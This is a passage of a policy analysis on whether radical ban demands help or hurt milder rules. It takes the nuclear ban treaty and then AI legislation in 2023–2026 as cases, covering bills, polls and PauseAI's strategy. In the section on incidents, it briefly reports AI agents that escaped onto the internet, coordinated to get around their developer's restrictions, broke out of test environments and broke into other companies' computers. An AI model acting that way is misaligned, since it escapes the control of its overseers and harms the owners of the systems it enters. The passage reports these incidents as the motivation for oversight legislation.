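Some governments that opposed the ban kept working on smaller steps and talking to its supporters. Germany warned at Nayarit that pressing ahead without the nuclear-weapon states might antagonise them and damage the NPT action plan. It later joined the Stockholm Initiative and, like Norway and the Netherlands, sent observers to the ban treaty's first meeting in 2022, where all three restated their commitment to NATO's nuclear policy.

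Kjølv Egeland, a scholar sympathetic to the ban, wrote in 2019 that pressure on American allies might never lead them to join, but could just as well make them keener to press nuclear-armed states to negotiate. Müller and Wunderlich described a similar possibility for NATO as a whole, in which the alliance might calm public protest by withdrawing the American B-61 bombs from Europe while still relying on nuclear weapons based elsewhere. Their other scenario was a backlash in which governments attacked the campaign and strengthened nuclear deterrence.

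The Stockholm Initiative partly fits Egeland's prediction. But NATO made no disarmament offer like the one Müller and Wunderlich described, and after 2022 its members became more worried about deterring Russia. Even a government under pressure from its voters would then have found it hard to offer a concession without alarming its allies.

### Whether the ban took effort away from the NPT

Critics also argue that diplomats spent years on the ban when they could have worked on achievable agreements. Williams says governments could, for example, have pressed Russia to negotiate, challenged China over its growing arsenal, or helped develop methods of verifying disarmament. One American ambassador asked why other countries hadn't helped put pressure on Pakistan, which was blocking talks on ending the production of bomb material.

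The same interviews largely contradict this argument for the United States. The officials said that taking part in the negotiations was never a serious option, and that senior leaders gave the conferences and the treaty no serious attention. The conferences and the treaty therefore can't have taken much of those leaders' time away from arms control.

The argument is stronger for the countries that led the campaign. Austria and Mexico have small disarmament staffs, and the conferences and working groups must have occupied some of their diplomats for years. But it isn't obvious what those diplomats would have achieved by working on something else. Russia had refused an American offer of further cuts, and Pakistan had resisted pressure from a superpower, so more effort from Austria or Mexico would probably not have changed either government's mind.

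Ban supporters also kept working through the NPT. At the 2022 review, Mexico spoke on behalf of the ban treaty's members and called the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. Governments came close to agreeing on a final document, but Russia blocked it. The ban treaty's members could have blocked it themselves if they had regarded their own treaty as a replacement for the NPT.

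### Did the ban divide the NPT, or did a divided NPT produce the ban?

Müller and Wunderlich argue that the stalling of step-by-step disarmament led to the ban treaty, rather than the other way round as critics claim. They trace the ban to the 2005 NPT review, when the Bush administration, backed by Russia and France, refused to honour disarmament commitments from earlier conferences. If a new government could discard the last agreed step, there was little point in negotiating the next one. Doctors campaigning against nuclear war concluded that they needed a process without vetoes, like the one that had produced the landmine ban, and founded ICAN two years later.

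Perkovich, who was much more worried about the treaty, largely agreed about its origins. He thought the nuclear-armed states had made a ban "nearly inevitable" by failing to show good faith. He cited a count by Reaching Critical Will, which found clear progress by 2015 on only five of the 22 disarmament actions agreed in 2010 and limited progress on six. American officials remembered the same period as productive because they were counting diplomatic activity, while their critics were looking for fewer weapons. The United States had a new treaty with Russia, and the five nuclear powers had agreed on a glossary of nuclear terms and a common format for reporting on their arsenals.

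This is the problem of reverse causation again, since radicals often appear where moderates are already failing. It weakens any argument that blames the ban for the poor state of the NPT merely because the ban exists. The ban could still have done harm, because a treaty that grew out of a dispute can make that dispute worse.

Perkovich himself worried that the treaty might weaken only the democracies' willingness to threaten nuclear retaliation, because campaigners could organise freely in Washington, London and Tokyo but hardly at all in Moscow or Beijing. That could embolden the democracies' rivals and make disarmament less likely. He also feared that governments would respond to the ban by making a public case for nuclear weapons. If voters agreed, those governments would feel less pressure to take smaller steps.

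The campaign's organisation gives some support to the first of these worries. Williams counts 86 ICAN partner organisations in the United States and 57 in France, but two in China and one in Russia. Müller and Wunderlich agree that the campaign's methods don't work in authoritarian states and criticise its supporters for ignoring the political consequences. But they doubt that Western governments would disarm alone, because majorities in NATO countries would be unlikely to abandon the alliance at a time of tension. So far they have been right. Sweden stayed out of the ban after an official inquiry warned that joining it would rule out NATO membership, and it joined NATO in 2024. The ban has therefore put less pressure on the democracies than Perkovich feared or its supporters hoped.

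The second worry is harder to dismiss. In the American experiment described earlier, one paragraph of government criticism turned many people against the treaty. But public arguments for nuclear deterrence have become much more common since Russia invaded Ukraine, and it would be difficult to tell how much of that increase is due to the ban.

In *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, Ritchie and Egeland (2018) defend the campaign. They argue that states without nuclear weapons can't force others to disarm, so the campaign tried to change what the world regards as acceptable through the UN, where every state has a vote. They treat opposition from the powerful as a normal part of such struggles. If they are right, a hostile reaction doesn't prove that the campaign was a mistake, though it doesn't show that the campaign is working either. Their theory is hard to test against nine years of evidence because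 it gives no date by which changed attitudes should lead to smaller arsenals.

### Inspections and the risk of withdrawal

Some of the alleged damage to the NPT is legal and easier to check. The first complaint is that the ban's negotiators didn't require countries to accept the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives international inspectors more power to look for secret nuclear work. Getting more countries to accept the protocol is a typical incremental measure. The negotiators left out the requirement partly because Brazil, Egypt and other participants hadn't accepted the protocol themselves.

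Müller and Wunderlich reply that countries that join the ban keep whatever inspection duties they already have, so the ban did not lower the standard. They still criticise the negotiators for missing an opportunity to raise it, and note that Sweden and Switzerland, early supporters of the humanitarian campaign, were dismayed by the weaker provisions.

Another fear is that countries might leave the NPT and claim that the ban is the better treaty. A small number of ban supporters have called for this, but Müller and Wunderlich found no sign in the leading supporters' behaviour that they agreed. A state that wanted its own nuclear weapons would also gain nothing by switching to the ban treaty, which prohibits them too.

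### The timing of the decline in arms control

If the push for a ban damaged step-by-step disarmament, the damage should appear after the campaign began to demand a treaty. The main alternative explanation for any such damage is hostility between the United States and Russia, which together hold most of the world's nuclear weapons.

| Date | Arms control and US–Russian relations | The ban campaign |
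|---|---|---|
| 2005 | NPT review fails after the United States disowns earlier commitments | ICAN does not yet exist |
| 2010 | New START signed; NPT review succeeds | Humanitarian language enters the NPT document |
| June 2013 | Obama offers to cut deployed weapons by up to a third; Russia does not respond in kind | One conference held, on facts only |
| February–March 2014 | Russia seizes Crimea | Chair at Nayarit calls for a ban |
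| 2022–2023 | Russia invades Ukraine, blocks the NPT review and suspends New START | Ban treaty in force; first meetings of its members |
| February 2026 | New START expires | More than 70 countries have joined |

The breakdown between the two largest nuclear powers began before the ban treaty existed. Russia had passed up further cuts by mid-2013, eight months before the Nayarit conference, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. Scheinman attributed the lack of progress to Russia rather than the ban, telling Williams that "progress is contingent on having a partner to work with".

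The goal of abolition may also have done some harm by making Russia suspicious. Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in a 2009 speech in Prague. According to Perkovich, Russian leaders suspected a plot, because the United States would have the stronger military in such a world. Their suspicion can't have been decisive at first, since they signed New START a year later. Still, it suggests that an absolutist goal can alarm a veto holder more when a rival government adopts it than when campaigners do.

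Hostility between Washington and Moscow explains the failure of the NPT review in 2022 better than the failure in 2015. The war in Ukraine was the immediate cause in 2022, when Russia refused to accept a paragraph about military activity near Ukrainian nuclear plants, including the one at Zaporizhzhia. The 2015 review failed after the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the text in a dispute over the Middle East. Neither US–Russian relations nor the ban caused that dispute, although disagreement over disarmament would have made a consensus difficult anyway.

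The 2026 review also ran into trouble, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) indicates. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) described continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute. The ban mainly concerns disarmament, so divisions in all three areas suggest that the NPT's difficulties go beyond the quarrel over the ban, though the ban may still have contributed to them.

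New START is another case where the dates misleadingly suggest a positive effect. The United States and Russia extended it in early February 2021, less than two weeks after the ban entered into force. But Biden, who became president two days before the ban took effect, had promised in his campaign to seek an extension, and the treaty would otherwise have expired within days. The extension ran out in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

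The timing is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the ban caused the decline of American and Russian arms control, but weaker evidence about smaller effects. Once two governments have stopped negotiating, there is little left for a ban campaign to disrupt and no moderate proposal for it to help pass.

### Where the nuclear-armed states and their allies stand

The ban has not brought its main targets any closer to joining. In 2018, when the UN General Assembly first voted on a resolution urging all countries to join, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states opposed it and no NATO member supported it. None of these states has joined since. In December 2022 Biden and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said jointly that the treaty was at odds with the existing system of non-proliferation and disarmament.

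Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, has moved a little toward the ban. In 2022 it switched from opposing the annual resolution to abstaining. The deputy speaker of its lower house attended the 2026 review conference as an observer, according to *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), a newsletter by a Japanese disarmament campaigner (Kawasaki 2026). The Labor Party, which had already promised to join the ban eventually, took power in 2022, so the changed vote may reflect the party's own views more than outside pressure.

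Kawasaki reports that the 2026 declaration by the ban's members calls the growing reliance on nuclear weapons, their continuing modernisation and moves to deploy new types alarming. The members don't claim that the nuclear-armed states are changing course. Kawasaki connects these developments with a debate in Japan about relaxing its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

The most useful judgement from the moderate side came from the Arms Control Association, an American group that has long worked for step-by-step agreements and sent a speaker to address the ban's members at the same conference. The group's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) credits the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but concludes that it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm. The group reached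 this conclusion even though it would benefit from a positive radical flank effect and had good reason to be polite to its hosts.

The speaker asked the ban treaty's members to use their meetings with the United States, Russia and China to press for smaller steps, including a freeze on the size of nuclear forces, renewed commitments not to test, and talks on a successor to New START. This pressure would be easier to trace than the stigma the treaty's supporters have mostly relied on, because diplomats would ask for a specific measure and the other government would have to answer.

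## What happened to AI legislation as pause and ban demands grew

Almost fifty years separated the NPT from the nuclear ban treaty. In AI policy, demands for a halt and proposals for milder rules have sometimes appeared within weeks of each other, but that timing doesn't by itself show that one produced the other.

| Date | Demand for a halt or ban | Limited measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months | |
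| November 2023 | | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| September 2025 | | The same governor signs a weaker bill, SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence | |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 25 March 2026 | Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announce a bill to halt AI data centres | |
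| 23 July 2026 | | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Greg Casar announce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | |
| 29 September 2026 | | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House |
| 2–3 December 2026 | | Members of Congress release the SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act |

The 2023 letter was milder than a ban, though its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. SB 1047 was a strict safety bill, not a ban. The table includes it because it failed and a weaker bill later succeeded, which is roughly what a positive flank effect would look like.

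AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Congress has so far passed nothing comparable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. So at the federal level, ban demands can only have influenced which subjects Congress discusses and what its draft bills contain.

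### The pause letter and the 2023 summit

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the Bletchley Park summit in June 2023, less than three months after the pause letter. The timing fits a flank effect, but when Sunak explained his reasons in a speech shortly before the summit, he quoted a different document. It was a May statement in which hundreds of AI experts said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't ask for a pause or any other specific policy. Sunak also said Britain would not rush to regulate.

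OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter. The new model could have alarmed the officials who planned the summit as much as the people who signed the letter.

The letter may still have helped by getting politicians and newspapers to discuss extreme risks before the May statement appeared. The evidence for a contrast effect is weaker, since Sunak didn't offer the summit as a milder alternative to a pause. The summit's results were modest. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models, but none of this was binding.

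### California's stronger bill and weaker law

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

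In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also asked a group of academics to advise the state on what those protocols should be.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. According to TechBriefly (2025), the law requires large developers to publish documents on how they follow best practices for safety and gives them a new channel for reporting serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. It leaves out SB 1047's mandatory audits, new agency and ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom said the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the AI industry grow.

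Of the four links examined here, this one is the strongest candidate for a positive effect. Governor Newsom judged both bills, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. When Newsom rejected the stronger bill, he publicly committed to some kind of safety rule, and the academics' report then gave Wiener a basis for the second bill. Without SB 1047, Newsom would not have written the veto message and would have had less reason to ask for the report.

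This case is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Wiener might have won a transparency law a year earlier if he had asked for one in 2024. Second, SB 1047 was a serious threat to the companies that opposed it, because the legislature had already passed it and could have sent Newsom another strict bill. The stronger alternative in the concession inequality therefore had a real chance of becoming law, while no federal ban on superintelligence has come close.

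New York adds little evidence for a flank effect. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, four months before the superintelligence statement, so the statement can't have influenced the vote. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Any pressure on her from the demand for a prohibition did not stop her from weakening the bill.

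### Moderate senators and the data centre moratorium

The March 2026 bill proposed an immediate halt to AI data centres until the country had strong safeguards, and a ban on exporting AI computing equipment to countries without similar ones. Sanders called for "serious public debate and democratic oversight", and Ocasio-Cortez wanted construction to stop "until we have a framework" for the dangers of AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

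The halt was therefore a way to bargain for regulation. According to Gizmodo, Congress would have had to pass certain laws to end it. These included government review and approval of AI systems before release, which is an incremental measure, and protections against higher electricity prices and job losses.

Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, reports that moderate Democratic senators including Mark Warner and John Fetterman dismissed the bill within hours, using the phrases "idiocy" and "China First". The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns. Leicht, who opposes a pause, says that a proposal by another moderate Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, hardly seemed to address the same issues.

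These reactions show that the moratorium was unpopular with senators whose votes it needed, but they aren't evidence of a negative flank effect, which would require Warner or Fetterman to have turned against a milder rule because of the moratorium. Attacking the moratorium could just as well have made it easier for them to support a testing law later without looking hostile to the industry.

The moratorium was also more achievable than most absolutist demands. According to Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had imposed moratoriums on data centres, and 12 states were considering statewide ones. A county can stop a building project without Congress, so companies have reason to offer concessions to local opponents. But the concessions may have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Ocasio-Cortez named higher electricity bills among the harms of data centres, and a company can address that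 complaint by paying for its own power supply.

The White House's hostility to AI rules predates the moratorium bill. In December 2025, three months before the bill, Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to Gizmodo.

### How the federal bills changed during 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were working on a federal AI framework that spring. The draft they published in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

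In July they introduced part of that framework as the FRONTIER Act. It required incident reports, risk-management plans and independent audits. The audits applied to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill overrode state law only on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risks. It also gave the government an emergency power.

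The FRONTIER Act's sponsors named differing state laws as the alternative to their bill, though they might have been expected to contrast it with the moratorium if ban demands make milder bills look reasonable. They did promise moderation. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan said the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", which could be an indirect reply to the moratorium. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, made the comparison with state laws when he praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

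State laws were a more believable threat than a moratorium because several states had already passed them. A company that disliked the FRONTIER Act could still prefer it to complying with a different rule in each state. Ordinary state regulation played the role that the ban plays in the bargaining model.

Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a permanent prohibition on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who violate it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) adds that advanced systems short of superintelligence would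 need federal approval before deployment once a pause ended.

By 4 December, Congress had three other serious proposals. Press releases carried by Targeted News Service date the draft text of the SAFE AI Act to 2 December and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act to 3 December. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

| Proposal | Regulator | Main rules for developers |
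|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New cabinet department | No superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI, then federal approval before deployment |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Testing by independent organisations; federal approval before release |
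| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department | Testing by independent organisations; government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The December bills look similar to the part of the ban bill that would apply after the pause. Schiff's bill requires approval before release, as Sanders and Casar's does, but it puts an existing department in charge of approval and doesn't stop development first. A supporter of the ban could reasonably think that the ban bill made it easier for moderates to propose these measures.

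But Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing approach into law. Schiff didn't need the ban bill to get the idea of approving models before release.

The bills also began to override less state law before Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The June draft overrode state rules broadly, the July bill did so for three functions, and none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The narrowing in July came six weeks before the ban was announced, so the ban could have contributed only to the later change.

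Moderates had also asked directly for that second step. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory safety standards and independent evaluations (ARI, 2026). They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The Future of Life Institute, which had published both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, also signed the letter.

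The organisation's signature on the letter makes it harder to separate the radical flank from the moderates. It called for a prohibition in one document and testing rules in another, so a senator could see the two demands as a single programme. The letter also described its standards as a "minimum threshold", which would lead a worried legislator to expect more requests.

The stronger bills may have lost some Republican support. Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan but has not formally signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

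### The incidents that both sides cited

Sponsors of the ban and of the milder bills gave much the same reason for acting. According to Sanders's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their systems had broken into other companies' computers.

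Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued for reporting rules on 23 July, six weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their ban. She said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors".

Later sponsors gave similar reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Don Beyer, another sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Schiff's reasons in September were also about the technology and the people building it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he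 wrote of researchers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" and said he was glad that the largest companies wanted regulation.

None of these statements mentions the ban bill. The simplest reading is that the incidents increased support for both a ban and testing rules. Ban campaigners may be part of Beyer's chorus, but it also includes scientists and company executives who have never asked for a ban.

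The milder bills weren't purely a response to the incidents either, because Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft in June. The incidents explain the bills' later, stricter terms better than they explain the bills' existence.

### Pressure from inside the companies

The office of Rep. Whitesides describes one bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, track how far AI systems can carry out AI research themselves.

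The employees' request was more drastic than a reporting law but less drastic than a ban, since it asked for the means to slow down rather than an order to do so. It probably influenced legislators partly because of who signed it, since a chief executive who asks for controls on the industry is hard to dismiss as ignorant of the technology.

This matters for a provision in the SAFE AI draft that might otherwise look like a victory for the ban campaign. It would let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require companies to keep humans involved in overseeing AI development. Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. But Schiff was already writing in September about the need to "properly and safely pace new developments". The word "pace" suggests he had the employees' statement in mind, although he doesn't name it.

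Casar has moved towards a narrower demand. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that he called in November for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thought it might even attract Republicans. The day before he first posted about the idea, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on some tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Casar's narrower ban and the SAFE AI Act's limits now partly overlap, but both may be responses to the speed of AI progress rather than to each other.

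Companies can also use their influence to keep a law weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fears that it would prevent stronger rules later. Similarly, in the experiment by Baron and colleagues, a company with a modest existing policy attracted less pressure than its rival. If fear of a ban encouraged Anthropic to propose a law, the ban campaign may have helped produce a competitor to the moderates' bills.

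### The White House accord and the midterm elections

Companies signed their accord with Trump on 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their bill. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The idea of outside monitors was circulating before the bill had a text, so the accord may not have been a concession meant to head off the ban. On 13 September, Schiff described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Three days later, the letter to the Senate mentioned the laboratories' recent voluntary commitments. Its signatories thought such commitments were inadequate, so the accord also fell short of what moderates wanted.

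Trump had little reason to fear a ban because he could veto it. He had also resisted slowing AI development because he thought China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). He may have worried more about the midterm elections, where data centres had become a prominent issue, or about the executives publicly asking for rules. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to oversight had put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

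The elections may also explain the timing of the strongest bills. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and the SAFE AI sponsors published their outline 16 days later. Bills that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January, so the December texts are mainly starting points for negotiation in the next Congress. Legislators risk little by including ambitious rules in such texts, and some of those rules may not survive once a bill has a chance of passing.

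Earlier in the autumn, few senators expected any AI bill to pass soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes three competing proposals: the Sanders ban, a safety bill from Hawley and a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, another Republican. Senators said none of them was advancing. A senator who wanted something milder than the ban could therefore choose a proposal that was not derived from it.

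### Whether opponents used the ban against weaker rules

A ban demand could also harm a testing law if opponents presented the two as the same thing. Warner and Fetterman criticised the moratorium itself, so their remarks aren't examples of this. Trump comes closer, since he has resisted both a slowdown and greater oversight. But his executive order against state laws came before either of the Sanders bills, so his opposition to regulation didn't start with them.

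The article in Reason criticizes the wording of the ban because the bill prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research, so by their own account it would outlaw models that companies are using now. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

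Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also defines superintelligence broadly, including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would probably expect superintelligence to mean something well beyond human ability. A ban this broad would cost the industry more but is less likely to pass, and in the bargaining model that combination can reduce the moderates' leverage.

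The list of traits creates a more specific problem for moderates. A testing law would require developers to find out whether their models can automate research or break into computers. Under the ban bill, the same findings could show that a model was illegal. A company that thought the ban could pass would have a new reason to fight the testing law, even if it had no objection to the tests. In the concession inequality, this would mean a higher q, the chance of a ban after the government grants the weaker rule.

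The risk remains hypothetical as long as companies think a ban is unlikely. It would become more serious if a ban gained support, which is also when the threat of one would give moderates the most leverage.

Supporters of the milder bills have done little to deny that more rules might follow. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, called it "only the first step" in the same statement where he argued for a bill that could pass. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states can build on. Maloy offers companies the most reassurance, promising them "clear rules", but even she wants to let Utah and other states add their own safeguards.

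Press releases would not include what sponsors and lobbyists tell legislators in private. A sponsor might tell a reluctant colleague that the SAFE AI Act is the best way to avoid something like the Sanders bill, and a lobbyist might tell the same colleague that the act leads to such a bill.

### What the polls asked

Several polls from September 2026 measured public attitudes toward AI in the weeks around the ban bill's release. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the largest. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, and *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of likely voters.

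| Poll | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
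| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |

Only the Bryson Gillette survey comes close to asking about a ban, but its 58% can't be counted as support for Sanders and Casar's bill. People can oppose companies building superintelligence without wanting to send anyone to prison for it. The survey also defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, while Sanders and Casar's definition covers systems that only match human performance.

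Support for a ban might also fall once people hear the case against it. If opposition to superintelligence fell by as much as the largest drop in the American experiment on the nuclear ban treaty, it would go from 58% to below half. But people may hold firmer views about AI than about a treaty most of them had never heard of.

Supporting limited rules looks safer with voters. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the poll of likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety first. A Republican legislator could cite those figures to justify supporting a testing law without endorsing a ban.

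But the question about safety and innovation made people choose between them. When AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately, about half said promoting innovation was extremely or very important. Many voters evidently want both. That helps sponsors who promise safety rules that won't hold back the industry, but opponents can still argue that a particular rule would do so.

Bryson Gillette also found that 61% of voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligence. That belief could lead someone to support a ban or a testing law, and the polls can't show whether hearing about the ban makes people more likely to support the testing law. AP-NORC began interviewing the day after Sanders and Casar unveiled their text, before most people could have heard much about it. To measure a flank effect, a pollster would have to describe the ban to a random half of the sample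 and then ask everyone about the SAFE AI Act.

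## The dispute among AI campaigners, moderates and critics

Nobody has yet measured whether the demand for an AI ban helps or harms weaker rules, but campaigners and their critics have argued about it at length. They know the movement from the inside, but they have reputations and budgets to protect, so their arguments are more useful for suggesting how a flank effect might work than for judging how large it is.

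### Why PauseAI asks for a pause

PauseAI wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) says the group began in the Netherlands in May 2023. The fullest account of its strategy is da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the article asks for donations; at the time, the group had only enough money to last until October 2026.

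At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI concludes that politicians can believe AI is dangerous and still do nothing, because no voters reward them for acting. An organised group of voters might change that in a way that lobbying with better briefings won't.

Da Rui and Fournes use the strategist Bill Moyer's scheme to explain who should do what. Moyer thought a lasting movement needs people in four roles.

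| Role | What people in it do | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the danger and make concern about it seem normal | Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton; science communicators |
| Change agent | Organise concerned people into a body of voters | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that draw on general anger about AI |

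The article says radical activists help by widening the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support without seeming extreme. But it doesn't count PauseAI among them. PauseAI holds protests to show how many voters care, and tries to look mainstream while doing so.

An organised constituency gives legislators a political reward for passing a reporting law. This differs from a contrast effect, which makes the law look mild. The constituency helps the reporting law only if people who joined to get a pause will also support something weaker. Fournes says they will. He describes the pause as an instrument and a large constituency as "the real product of our work", one that would also help to win red lines, an international agency or better verification.

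Fournes's own appeal in September 2026 raises doubts about that. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic, warning that leading companies were racing towards systems they feared they couldn't control, as Overton (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*. Fournes thought the resulting publicity might be the best chance the movement would ever get, and urged supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and legislators. The FRONTIER Act was already before Congress, but he suggested asking Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, Britain to host a summit on one, and other governments to press the United States to join. He didn't suggest asking anyone for a testing or reporting law, so PauseAI wasn't directing its supporters towards the moderates' bills. The calls may still have made AI safety look popular, which could help any bill.

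Fournes has also conceded that officials sometimes act without a constituency. When a critic brought up the "Fable ban", a one-off order by the US executive against an AI model, Fournes replied that another president could undo such an order as quickly as it was made. US landmine policy, which changed with almost every president, supports his point.

### Whether it helps to be blunt about extinction

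Many campaigners demand a ban because they see it as the honest thing to do. If they believe superintelligence could kill everyone, asking for a reporting law would misrepresent what they think is necessary. They may hope their demand makes audiences more receptive to a moderate request, but they would make it anyway. For them, the flank effect is a side benefit, and it reassures them that they are doing little harm if they turn out to be wrong.

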